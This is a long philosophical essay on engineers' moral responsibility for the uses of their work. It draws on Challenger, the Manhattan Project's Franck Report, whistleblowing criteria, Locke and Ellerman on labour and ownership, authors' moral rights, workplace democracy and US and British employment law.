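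Davis argued that Lund should have kept thinking like an engineer. American engineers' main code of ethics requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Davis understood such a code as an agreement among engineers that protects each of them. An engineer who refuses alone is easy to pressure or replace, but one who can say that any other engineer would also refuse is in a stronger position. Lund benefited when other engineers kept the agreement, so fairness required him to keep it too. His approval was also worth having only because he was an engineer, since NASA could have asked Mason for a manager's decision.

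De George could accept most of this. NASA's own procedure asked for the engineers' approval, so Lund was not taking over someone else's decision. Davis adds that a manager may overrule an engineer but has no authority over the engineer's professional judgment. Mason could have overruled Lund and taken responsibility for the launch himself, but he had no right to Lund's approval as an engineer after telling him to stop thinking like one.

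Lund was unusual in being able to stop the launch. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who also opposed it, could only argue. According to a case study from Santa Clara University, he could do nothing effective without violating what he saw as his obligations to his employer. After he spoke publicly about the company's part in the disaster, colleagues treated him as a traitor, and Thiokol eventually put him on permanent leave.

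Lund's engineers also agreed with one another, and their objection was about whether a seal would hold. The Microsoft employees who opposed the JEDI contract objected to its purpose. They might appeal to the word "welfare" in the code, which the textbook reads broadly enough to include satisfying relationships and freedom of movement. But colleagues who believed that a stronger American military made people safer could appeal to the same word. Davis's agreement among engineers gives little guidance on such questions, because an engineer can't expect other engineers to give any particular answer.

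### Many hands

Mason, Lund and the NASA managers all contributed to the launch, and each could blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson had named this kind of difficulty *the problem of many hands* in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the result, but Thompson did not conclude that nobody is. Davis points out that Thompson was describing a lack of information, which an investigation might remedy, and that people usually know their own part even when outsiders do not.

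Sometimes an investigation would find nobody to blame. Suppose the engineer knows that the targeting software is reliable only up to 300 metres. The sales manager knows that the army flies its drones at 500 metres but has never heard of the limit. The executive who approves the contract knows neither fact. The software then mistakes refugees for soldiers. The company's staff together knew enough to foresee this, but no one person did.

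In a 2015 book on the problem, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart concentrated on gaps of this kind, in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. One way to close the gap is to ask what each person could have done, instead of who is responsible for the deaths. The engineer could have written the limit into the manual and asked how high the drones would fly. The sales manager could have asked whether the software had limits. Both could have asked without anybody's permission, and either question might have prevented the deaths.

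Under this proposal, an employed engineer's responsibility covers five things that may be within their power: finding out what the product is for, warning about dangers, objecting to the plan, refusing to work on it, and leaving. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes dividing responsibility among companies according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It notes that some risks arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's, as the software's limit did with the drone's altitude.

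The proposal could excuse engineers too easily. An engineer who warns a manager, hears that the sale will go ahead, and returns to work still contributes to the result. The warning even makes his position worse in one respect, because he can no longer plead ignorance. If warning and objecting fail to prevent a wrong, he still has to decide whether to take part in it.

Davis argues that sharing responsibility among many people leaves each with a very small share of a compensation bill, but does not reduce anyone's blame or obligation to explain their own part. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed three patients and seriously burned three others. The causes included at least two software errors, a faulty switch, poor testing and, in at least two cases, negligence by the hospital. Davis argues that the manufacturer's engineers were responsible for investigating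 and reporting as soon as the machine seemed to be involved, before anyone knew whose fault it was.

That is a sound account of what the engineers had a duty to do, but the manufacturer was slow to do it. It told hospitals more than once that the machine could not have given an overdose, and a hospital physicist in Texas, working with the machine's operator, was the first to reproduce one of the faults.

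### When warnings fail

An engineer whose managers ignore a warning can take it to a regulator or a newspaper. De George set conditions for this as well, because he thought that employees normally owe their company some loyalty. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* lists them roughly as follows:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
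2. The employee has reported the threat to their superior, objected to it, and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. The employee has tried the other internal procedures, as far as the danger to others and their own safety make this reasonable.
4. The employee has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

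De George held that the first three conditions make whistleblowing permissible and that all five make it obligatory. According to the Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing*, he insisted on the second condition because an employee who has not first told a supervisor is not clearly justified in telling anyone else.

If the targeting engineer learns that the army has attacked civilians, has objected all the way up the company, and has kept the emails, he meets the first four conditions. He may fail the fifth, because newspapers have already reported the army's record and the sale went ahead anyway. He would then be free to speak but not obliged to. This limit seems reasonable given the risks of whistleblowing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that employers demote, bully and dismiss whistleblowers, some of whom go to prison. Their legal protection varies by country.

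De George's fifth condition also has the odd result that his criteria did not require Boisjoly to give evidence to the presidential commission, because the astronauts were already dead and he could no longer prevent the harm. Davis used the case in 1996 to argue for a different basis for the duty to speak, which is that employees should reveal a serious wrong if they justifiably believe that their work for the organisation will otherwise contribute to it. If Boisjoly had stayed silent, his earlier work would have helped Thiokol to give a misleading account of the accident.

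The engineer's contribution affects the duty in Davis's version but not in De George's. Under De George's conditions, an engineer and an office cleaner who found the same documents would have the same duty. Under Davis's, the engineer would have a duty that the cleaner lacks, and so would a salesperson who had worked on the contract.

### Improving the organisation

De George also thought that companies should not be organised so that safety depends on exceptional courage. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) describes the disagreement that followed. One side wanted organisations to build structures that make ethical behaviour easier. The other feared that employees would use "the organisation" as an excuse, so it wanted to stress individual accountability even more.

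In her 2018 book *Reclaiming the System*, the philosopher Lisa Herzog argued that employees share a duty to improve the organisation they work in. Organisations affect what their members notice and what they dare to say. Subordinates may keep bad news from a manager who dislikes hearing it, and a specialist may not realise that somebody in another department needs a particular fact. No single employee can correct this, but a company's culture consists largely of what its employees do. Herzog therefore asks people to use their roles to change the organisation, and expects more of those with more power.

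In the drone company, Herzog's duty would apply long before anyone had heard of the refugees. The engineer could ask for a regular meeting with the sales staff, and an executive could require it. *What's my role?* (2024) reports a remedy of Thompson's, to create separate oversight bodies and give conflicting responsibilities to different people, which only senior people could carry out. Someone whose bonus depends on the sale would then no longer approve its safety.

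It is not obvious when an employee has done enough to meet Herzog's duty. An engineer could stay for years on a project he thinks wrong, telling himself that he is changing the company from within. The duty gives him a reason to try to change it, but does not excuse what he builds in the meantime.

### What software engineers do about their concerns

All these duties assume that engineers can find things out and make themselves heard. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, and what they did about it. Between May and August 2022 they received 115 responses from six continents and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Respondents had been coding for 17 years on average. The most common concern was military uses (mentioned by 17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising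 (13) and surveillance (11).

The outcome depended partly on how much of the business the objection threatened:

| Object of concern | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a safety simulation for lifting cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding of map coordinates that would have denied some people insurance | The client rejected a fix, and a manager threatened to dismiss the engineer |
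| A product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | No change to the design could have met the objection |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The same engineer reported both the crane error and the coordinate problem. He was no less persuasive the second time, and he offered a practical solution, which was to add a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client told him she did not care, and he resigned after the threat.

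Some engineers got further by hiding their reasons. A machine-learning researcher who worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to drop software that would identify faces in favour of software that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He told them the team had too few staff for the harder project. He influenced the decision, but his managers learned nothing about the ethical problem, so they could return to the original plan once they had hired more people.

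Refusals ranged from open to secret. An engineer at a hospital software company refused to rush out an update that might endanger patients and told his manager to discipline or dismiss him for it, and management reconsidered. One respondent's company let anyone opt out of military projects. Other engineers deliberately did poor work or pretended to finish a task. Those tactics may slow a project, but managers then miss a warning they could have acted on.

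Leaving had mixed results too. One respondent turned down a contract, saw the company hire somebody else, and wished they had taken the job and done it badly. Another heard that the client had cancelled the project after he resigned. Whether leaving makes a difference therefore seems to depend on the project, and the engineer may not know in advance.

Respondents said that having a family to support and needing the job made it harder to act. Immigrants whose visas depended on their jobs might have to leave the country if they did not quickly find another. Objections could also be harder to raise with a friendly boss, and one interviewee found it easier to confront a manager he knew only through remote work. These pressures can reduce how much blame someone deserves for staying on a wrongful project, though they do not make the project acceptable.

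Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so the study cannot show how many engineers have them or how often objections succeed. It also reflects the labour market of 2022. One interviewee said that every developer he knew had found work within a week or two even during the 2008 financial crisis, and concluded that engineers had a duty to be "sticks in the mud about ethics". For their 2025 study, Sum and colleagues interviewed some technology workers who had been out of work for more than a year. If engineers who quit now risk longer unemployment, the case for requiring them to quit is weaker.

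### Somebody else's module

The engineers in that survey had noticed a problem, but others take responsibility only for their own components. Widder and Nafus (2022) describe this attitude in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, based on interviews with 27 people who build AI systems at companies, universities and open-source projects. They trace it partly to *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also gives each engineer a technical reason not to think about the other parts or the people who will use them.

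Interviewees at every point in the chain placed responsibility elsewhere. A researcher developing general methods compared himself to someone whose machine makes pipes, which a customer turns into gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation did not think it was his job to correct biased output, and said the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was closer to the users, but program managers dealt with them, and he was glad to be able to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

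The division of labour makes some of these statements partly true. The researcher could not know what everyone would do with a general method. But the technical lead could have asked to attend his company's conversations with customers. Instead, he liked not knowing and was helping the company change its procedures to keep him out of them.

Some interviewees acted without knowing every use of their work. One team removed parts of its face-detection tools that would have made it easy to build a system for recognising individuals. Anyone determined to build one still could, but it would take more work. The library engineer in the drone example could do something similar without investigating the library's users.

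Others wanted information they did not have. One person who worked on a software framework could not say whether the US Army used it, and wanted to know where it went and for what purpose. Another learned from an executive announcement that the company had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but regretted having no chance to take part in it.

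Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how widespread these attitudes are, and all but one of the interviewees were men. Later work mostly supports the general picture but does not measure it again. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviews the literature and lists modularity and lack of power to act among four common barriers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* adds that the same happens within a single organisation when several teams and levels of management share responsibility. In November 2026, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* still relied on Widder and Nafus's interviews for engineers' own attitudes.

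### The limit, and the problem of ignorance

An employed engineer is responsible for contributing to a wrong if they knew about it or could reasonably have found out, and if they could have stopped contributing without a sacrifice out of proportion to the harm. They are not responsible for the decision itself unless they helped make it. The table applies this limit to the targeting engineer, assuming he could find other work.

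| What the engineer knew and did | Responsibility for the killing |
|---|---|
| Did not know about the army's record and had no reason to ask | None |
| Suspected something and chose not to ask | Some, because he could and should have found out |
| Knew, objected, and carried on | Some, though less than the managers who made the sale |
| Found out later and left at once | None for work he did in justified ignorance, though he may still owe a warning |

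A company could exploit the first row by never telling its engineers who the customers are. The engineers would then seem to bear no responsibility, whatever purpose their work served.

Secrecy can excuse engineers without excusing the company. If a woman gives a nurse poison for a patient, says it is medicine, and the patient dies, criminal law treats the nurse as an innocent agent and the woman as the murderer. Managers who hide a customer's record from the people doing the work are in a similar position to the woman. The comparison is less helpful when nobody knows all the relevant facts, as with the software that failed above 300 metres. The managers may then be responsible for running a company in which such facts do not reach the people who need them.

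Engineers can also know that they don't know what their work is used for. Even when they can learn nothing about the customer from the code, as with Hossam Nasr's work on Azure, newspaper reports that their company supplies an army give them a reason to ask whether their own work is involved. Davis also considers ignorance a poor excuse because people can take on responsibility as well as have it imposed on them. A profession could require its members to know what their work is for before they start it.

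If the engineer asks which customer his work is for and the company refuses to answer, he cannot find out, but he can still refuse the work or leave. Whether he should depends on how likely the customer is to use it for harm. Suppose a software company assigns projects at random, and 2 of its 200 customers are likely to use its products to attack civilians. An engineer who knows nothing else about his project has a 1 per cent chance of working for one of them. At a defence company that also assigns projects at random, but where 2 of the 5 customers are likely to do so, the chance is 40 per cent, and he would find it hard to justify staying without an answer. If he left, he might be giving up his job over a harmless project, because the company would not tell him even if his customer was one of the other three.

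## Whether responsibility gives a right to decide

An engineer who knowingly helps an army to do wrong, and could have refused, shares responsibility for the result. It does not follow that the engineer should help to decide which armies the company supplies. In June 1945, two months before the bombing of Hiroshima, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had to consider whether sharing responsibility gives someone a right to decide.

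### What the makers of the bomb asked for

Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, completed a secret report for the government on 11 June. In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote that earlier scientists could "disclaim direct responsibility" for how people used their discoveries, but that they themselves could not, because nuclear weapons were far more dangerous than any previous invention. They feared that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that countries would need to control such weapons together. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

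They claimed a great deal of responsibility but asked for little power. Of the five forms of say, they sought the second, being heard. They wrote that the project's scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. They felt obliged to speak because they knew of a danger that almost nobody else had heard of, and they wanted the country's political leaders, not only its military commanders, to weigh the decision.

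They wrote their report after the Interim Committee, which advised the government on nuclear policy, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). According to von Hippel and Yoshida's *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016), Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, passed the report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson asked for the views of the committee's scientific panel, which consisted of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer.

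The panel replied on 16 June with *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). Compton, Lawrence and colleagues said they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that "we, as scientific men, have no proprietary rights" in such matters, and "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that the bomb created.

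The panel's modesty seems inconsistent with its advice, since its members had just given Stimson an opinion on a military question. But he had asked for that opinion, which gave them a standing that Franck's group lacked. They also reported that their colleagues disagreed about how to use the bomb. A rule that the bomb's makers should decide would therefore not have settled the matter, because they would still have needed a way to decide among themselves.

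The panel denied that scientists had a claim based on ownership or expertise. Makers can also appeal to their authorship, responsibility, conscience, or membership of the organisation.

### Labour as a source of property

Ownership would give engineers the most say over how their work is used, since an owner can refuse to sell. The philosopher John Locke argued in 1689 that people own their labour and come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. If labour creates property, perhaps engineers own part of what they build.

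Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked why mixing what I own with what I don't own isn't just a way of losing what I own. If I pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, I waste the juice and do not come to own the sea. He also asked why labour should entitle someone to the whole object and not just the value the labour adds. An engineer who makes a program 1 per cent more valuable might then deserve a bonus, but not control over who buys it.

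*John Locke*, an essay on the website Libertarianism.org, replies that tomato juice is not labour. Locke cared about labour because people must work on the world to stay alive. The reply is fair for a farmer whose family will eat the crop, but weaker for an engineer, who lives on a salary and does not need to own the program.

A different reading of Locke comes closer to the engineers' own thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* describes James Tully's view that Locke gave makers rights over what they make because God has rights over human beings as their maker. Jeremy Waldron objected that human makers would then have rights as absolute as God's. Gopal Sreenivasan answered that human makers have weaker rights because they only make things out of what already exists, while God creates. A. John Simmons rejects the reading, partly because Locke thought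 that we have property in our own persons even though we did not make ourselves.

Engineers would have trouble using even Tully's version. They seldom begin with anything unowned, because they work on the company's existing code with the company's computers. They have also accepted wages, and Locke wrote that "the Turfs my Servant has cut" become the master's property. The servant has sold his labour, so whatever it produces belongs to the buyer. Simmons thinks Locke underestimated how dependent wage labour would make the poor. That dependence weakens the argument against a worker with no other way to live, but the argument remains fairly strong against an engineer with several job offers.

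Even if engineers owned their work, they could choose its buyers but would lose control over its use once they sold it. An artisan in Channapatna, for example, can refuse to sell someone a pair of bangles, but cannot tell a buyer where to wear them.

### Whether wages settle the matter

The economist David Ellerman denies that wages can settle the claim to a say. *The Democratic Firm* (Ellerman, 2012) imagines an entrepreneur who rents a van, hires an assistant, and uses both to rob a bank. The assistant tells the judge that he is in the same position as the van's owner, because each of them sold a service and only the entrepreneur is responsible for how it was used. The judge would not accept this. The owner can hand over the van and go home, but the assistant has no way to hand over his own actions. He took part in the robbery, so he shares responsibility for it.

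Ellerman points out that the assistant does not become a tool when the work is legal. All the people who work in a company are jointly responsible for what it produces, and the law should assign the results to whoever is in fact responsible for them. He writes the results as a list of gains and costs, (*Q*, −*K*, −*L*), where *Q* is the output, *K* the equipment and materials used up, and *L* the labour.

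Suppose that a company's staff use up $4 million of computing and supplies and receive $5 million in wages to produce software worth $10 million. The company keeps the difference:

Residual = *Q* − *K* − *L* = $10 million − $4 million − $5 million = $1 million

In Ellerman's scheme the staff would own the software and owe the $4 million. They would be left with $6 million, which is their present wages plus the residual. As owners they would also choose the customers. If they turned down the only buyer, they would have no income and would still owe the $4 million.

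Ellerman (2018), in *Worker Cooperatives as Based on First Principles*, complains that the left and the right both ignore this argument because they are busy disputing whether the means of production should be social or private property. The argument is good against the idea that a contract can remove an engineer's moral responsibility, but less convincing about ownership. Two friends who build a shed as a present for a neighbour are jointly responsible for the shed, but it belongs to the neighbour. Engineers could likewise remain responsible for having built a program and still agree in advance that somebody else will own it. Ellerman could answer that the friends owned the shed before they gave it away, whereas employees never own the product at all. But even if engineers owned the program briefly and then sold it on agreed terms, they would have no more control afterwards than they do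 now.

Ellerman's argument would also not give engineers a special position. He assigns the product to everybody who works in the enterprise, including managers, so the engineers who wrote the software would share the decision with the people who process invoices.

### Authors' rights after a sale

Authors in many countries keep some rights, called *moral rights*, over a work after they sell it. Under article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main treaty on the subject, authors who have transferred their economic rights can still claim authorship. They can also object to any distortion or mutilation of the work, or "other derogatory action" in relation to it, that would harm their "honor or reputation". These rights look like a promising model for engineers, because the maker keeps them after selling the work.

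The phrase "derogatory action" makes the model even more promising. Global INCH's *derogatory action* explains that countries added the phrase to the convention to cover harmful uses that leave the work itself unchanged. Engineers usually object to this kind of use, since the army may run the software exactly as its author wrote it.

Four Soviet composers, including Dmitri Shostakovich, made such a complaint when Twentieth Century Fox used their music in *The Iron Curtain* (1948), a film about Soviet spies. They said they opposed this political use of their music, though the studio had not distorted it. A New York court rejected their claim, partly because it saw no clear standard for judging it, but a French court later ruled against the studio. The United States had not yet joined the Berne Convention, but joining does not guarantee a uniform result, because the convention leaves the means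 of redress to national law.

National copyright laws often give engineers no right to object to changes in their work. The British act of 1988 excludes computer programs from the right to object to derogatory treatment. It also largely removes that right from employees when the employer owns the copyright and has not named them as authors. The American statute of 1990 covers only certain works of visual art and excludes works made for hire. These exclusions have practical reasons. Programs need constant changes, and if 200 programmers had each kept a right to object, a company could hardly repair or sell the product.

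Even if a country removed the exclusions, the right would still protect the wrong person, because it concerns harm to the author's honour or reputation. The targeting engineer is one anonymous employee among many, so nobody thinks less of him when the drone kills refugees. The library engineer publishes under her own name, so she would have a fair complaint if the drone's manufacturer advertised that it used her code. But the manufacturer could satisfy her by removing her name, which would protect her reputation and leave the refugees in as much danger as before.

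Moral rights therefore support a right to disown a use, and occasionally a right to veto one that publicly disgraces a named author. Engineers who object to a contract because of what it will do to other people need a different argument.

### No responsibility without control

It seems unfair to hold people responsible for something they cannot control. The targeting engineer, now employed by a defence company, might say that if people blame him for the refugees' deaths, he should help to choose the customers. But the unfairness would also disappear if nobody held him responsible, or if he could stay out of the work, so the company could avoid it without giving him a say in who the customers are.

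The easiest way to try to relieve an engineer of responsibility is to announce that the managers bear all of it. The company can promise to pay his legal costs, and the public may agree to blame only the executives who signed the contract. This would protect him from the cost of lawsuits and from bad publicity, but it would not change what he did or what he knew when he did it. As Ellerman's example of the bank robber shows, an employee cannot sign away responsibility for his own actions.

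A right to refuse work fits an employed engineer's responsibility better than a veto does. He is responsible for his own contribution, but not for the sale unless he helped to arrange it. Refusing lets him control that contribution, while a veto would also give him control over his colleagues' contributions and the company's property, for which he is not responsible.

Engineers can make little use of a right to refuse if they don't know what their work is for, so the principle also supports telling them. Less directly, it supports giving them a hearing. Engineers have a duty to warn about dangers they can see, and a warning does little good if nobody has to read it or reply. Managers would then have to respond to engineers' warnings, though they would not have to take their advice.

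What an engineer would lose by refusing also matters. An engineer whose visa depends on the job has much less control over whether they take part than a colleague who could quickly move to another team. If the company wants to hold both to the same standard, it has to make sure both can refuse without losing too much.

The hardest case is finished work. If an engineer writes software that helps rescue drones find earthquake survivors, and two years later the company sells it to an army to find targets, the only work he can still refuse is maintenance. Franck's group were in a similar position, because they said that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for building one so quickly, and Germany had surrendered in May.

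The principle gives the rescue engineer little help. If he could not have foreseen the sale to the army, he is not to blame for having done the work, so he has no responsibility that the company must balance with control. If he could have foreseen it, he had control at the time, because he could have declined the project or asked for a written limit on its use. If the company breaks such a limit, he has a strong complaint, but it comes from the broken promise. A nurse who had joined the project to advise on rescue work, on the same assurance, could make the same complaint.

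### Conscience and one's own part

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not going to have a bomb, and the project continued without him. CERN Courier calls him a notable exception, since few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, although Germany was close to defeat and Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

Bernard Williams's idea of integrity explains why such a departure can matter even if it changes nothing. An employer who requires people to act against their deepest commitments demands more than their labour, and so has a reason to let an objector withdraw, whether or not the objector is right. Rotblat, for example, had a good claim to refuse to work on the bomb without having to persuade Oppenheimer that it was wrong.

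Conscience can support a right to refuse work on a project but not a right to stop it, because only the right to refuse can be given to everyone at once. In a team of ten engineers working on a project for an army, three might think it wrong to supply the army, and seven might think it wrong to leave the country badly defended. If the three can move to other work, all ten can act as their consciences require. If the three can veto the project, they can prevent the other seven from doing so.

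A rule protecting conscience also covers refusals that most engineers would dislike, because the employer does not judge whether the objector is right. An engineer who refuses to work on targeting software would have the same protection as one who refuses to work on software for a refugee charity. A company could reduce the problem by listing kinds of work that anyone may decline, such as weapons, and asking people to opt out before a project starts. It would then have to make a moral judgment about what to list, but not about each employee.

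If enough engineers refuse to work on a project, they can stop it even though none of them has a veto. According to a 2026 article in IPS Journal, engineers who build generative AI are expensive to hire and difficult to replace, which gives them more power than they may realise. They do have this power, but being hard to replace does not give them a right to decide. The only employee who knows how the payroll system works could also bring a company to a halt, but that would not entitle the employee to choose the company's customers.

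### A vote for everyone who works there

Workplace democrats think employees should have a vote on how their company is run, as citizens do on how their country is run. The political scientist Robert Dahl made the best-known case for this in his 1985 book *A Preface to Economic Democracy*. The central idea, which he had stated a year earlier in "Democracy in the Workplace," published in *Dissent*, is that anyone who thinks states should be democratic has to think the same about businesses.

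*Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy* (Mayer, 2001) sets out Dahl's argument that members of an association have a right to an equal share of power when seven conditions hold. The most important are that the association makes decisions that bind its members, that each adult's good deserves equal consideration, and that the members are about equally qualified to judge which matters need a collective decision. When people have equally good claims to something divisible, such as votes, each should get an equal share.

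Dahl thought critics could seriously challenge two of these conditions for companies. They might say that a company's rules do not bind anybody, since employees can leave. He replied that dismissal is a severe enough penalty to make obedience not fully voluntary. Critics might also say that shareholders and their managers are better judges of the company's interests. Dahl answered that workers have at least as much reason to care about its future, because an investor can sell shares far more easily than a worker can change jobs.

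Mayer accepts Dahl's principle that equals deserve equal treatment, but denies that it gives employees a right to vote in their company, because they come under its authority voluntarily in a way that residents do not come under a state's. He thinks voters should introduce workplace democracy if they expect it to do good, but need not otherwise. The disagreement depends largely on how free employees are to leave, so Dahl's argument is stronger for a warehouse worker in a town with one large employer than for most software engineers.

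Even if Dahl is right, employees get a vote because they are subject to the company's decisions, not because they make its products. The cleaner is as subject to those decisions as the engineer and gets the same vote. Roberto Frega, Lisa Herzog and Christian Neuhäuser reviewed the wider debate on workplace democracy in 2019. The arguments for it that they considered are based on the analogy between companies and states, meaningful work, avoiding unjustified hierarchy, and the benefits for political democracy. None of these is a reason to give extra votes to whoever designed the product.

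Engineers might also share in the decision but be outvoted, and the army would still get their targeting software. If 60 of a company's 1,000 employees built the software, they would have 6 per cent of the votes. Their colleagues may believe in the contract or fear for their jobs without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* acknowledges that democratic companies may favour their own members at the expense of outsiders.

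Existing arrangements give employees different amounts of power. Large German companies have workers' representatives on their supervisory boards. In the steel and mining industry, shareholders and workers have equal votes, and a neutral arbiter settles conflicts. In other industries where the two sides formally have equal numbers, the shareholders always hold the chair, which has the casting vote.

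Owners may object that the company is theirs to run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an example from the philosopher Christopher McMahon, in which lending friends a car does not give the owner authority over everything they do. Owning a thing does not give someone authority over people. This is a good reply in a dispute about how managers treat engineers, but a poor one in a dispute about which customers the company sells to, because ownership does let the owner decide who may have the car. McMahon's point therefore helps an engineer who wants to refuse an order more than one who wants to stop a sale.

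Some supporters of workplace democracy ask for less than Dahl. Jacob and Neuhäuser (2018), in *Workplace Democracy, Market Competition and Republican Self-Respect*, examine three arguments for it and conclude that none shows that every workplace must be democratic. But they think workers who want to work in a democratic company should have a fair opportunity to do so. On this view, an engineer could look for an employer that gives its staff a vote, but could not demand a vote from an employer that does not.

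### People with a better claim

If anyone outside management should have a say in selling the targeting software, the refugees seem to have a stronger claim than the engineer, because they may lose their lives, which is worse than any distress the sale may cause him. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in a 2007 article that people should have a say in decisions that may affect their interests. He included everyone who might be affected, because nobody can tell who will be until the decision has been made. If the company refuses to sell to the army, its software won't affect the refugees, so a rule that counted only people actually affected would make their right to vote depend on the result. Goodin recognised that his principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

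No company could hold such a vote, and the refugees will probably not hear of the contract until it is too late. Engineers can reply that they at least work at the company and can speak for people outside it. This is a good reason to listen to them, but they may be mistaken about what those people want. Engineers who refuse to supply any army might think they are protecting civilians, while civilians under bombardment are asking for air defences. Someone who speaks for people they cannot consult should offer evidence about those people's interests but should not vote on their behalf.

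There are sometimes better ways to include outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that when a decision affects a clearly defined group, such as a hospital's patients, the organisation can involve them directly. When the effects are more diffuse, it argues that general laws have to protect people, however democratic the company is.

A second objection is that nobody elected the engineers. Those who object to a contract may be richer, younger or more left-wing than the public, and the public cannot remove them. The IPS Journal article argues that the people closest to AI should have a voice because they can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public do. They often can, and this supports the kind of hearing that Franck's group wanted. But seeing a risk early does not give them special authority to decide whether it is worth taking.

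Engineers can point out that nobody elected the executives either. This weakens the objection to consulting engineers or giving employees some votes, but a veto creates another problem. Suppose a product needs work from five teams, and each team has an independent 80 per cent chance of approving a customer. If every team has a veto, the chance that the sale goes ahead is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The company would turn away most customers, even though each team would accept most of them. Engineers could also use a veto to block a harmful sale, but not to help people who are harmed because the company refused to sell.

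The objection that elected governments should make these decisions applies particularly to defence. Brad Smith relied on it in 2018 when he defended Microsoft's bid for the JEDI contract. It is a strong objection, because voters can remove a government that fights an unjust war or leaves the country undefended. If engineers could decide which weapons the army has, they would be making a public decision without having to answer to voters for it.

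In 1945, however, the public could not take part in the decision either. Congress as a whole had not heard of the bomb, and the Franck Report, which might have started a debate, was secret. It reached a wide audience only in May 1946, with cuts. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that the censors removed political passages as well as technical ones. One deleted sentence expressed the fear that an early, unannounced attack might lead other nations to compare the United States to Germany. When a government keeps a decision secret, the people working on it may be almost the only citizens able to question it. That strengthens their claim to be heard by elected leaders, but it does not entitle them to decide in the leaders' place.

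The objection also proves less about companies than Smith needed. A government's decision to buy software does not oblige Microsoft to sell it. As long as the company is free to decline, someone inside it has to decide whether to sell, and democratic control of the army does not determine who. It does not rule out individual refusal either. During the Second World War, the United States conscripted millions of men but let some conscientious objectors avoid combat. If it could do that in wartime, a software company can usually let an engineer opt out of work on a contract.

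The table shows which forms of say each argument can support for an employed engineer.

| Argument | Being told the use | Being heard | Refusing one's own part | Vetoing the use | Sharing in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour as property | No | No | No | No | Only in Ellerman's version, with all staff |
| Authors' moral rights | No | No | Only removing one's name | Rarely, if the use disgraces a named author | No |
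| No responsibility without control | Yes | Yes, for warnings | Yes | No | No |
| Conscience | Yes, so that one can refuse | No | Yes | No | No |
| Workplace democracy | Yes, as a voter | Yes | No | No | Yes, equally with all staff |

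## What employment law allows engineers to demand

An engineer with a good moral case for refusing a project can still lose their job for refusing it. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer may dismiss them for any reason that no law or contract forbids. British employers need a fair reason to dismiss anyone who has worked for them long enough, but refusing a lawful and reasonable instruction can be one. What engineers can demand therefore depends on exceptions in statutes and court judgments. Legislators and judges created most of these exceptions to protect pay and working conditions or to expose crimes and dangers, and few of them cover objections to a product's purpose.

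### Who owns what an engineer makes

Under the US Copyright Act of 1976, anything an employee writes as part of the job is a "work made for hire". The employer counts as its author and owns it, unless the two sign an agreement that says otherwise. The British copyright act of 1988 treats the employee as the author of a program but the employer as its first owner.

Contractors start from a better position than employees. In the 1980s a charity for homeless people commissioned a sculpture from James Earl Reid and planned to take it on tour. Reid thought the material was too weak to travel and refused to return the sculpture. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that Reid was not the charity's employee, so the sculpture was not a work made for hire. A freelance programmer can also keep the copyright in a program, but companies usually ask contractors to sign it away before they start.

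An invention in the United States belongs first to the inventor, so technology companies have new employees sign a contract that assigns their future inventions to the company. In California, the contract cannot cover an invention that an employee made entirely in their own time, without the company's equipment or trade secrets, unless the invention relates to the company's business or grew out of the employee's work. Engineers at a company with as many lines of business as Google may have few inventions that qualify for this protection.

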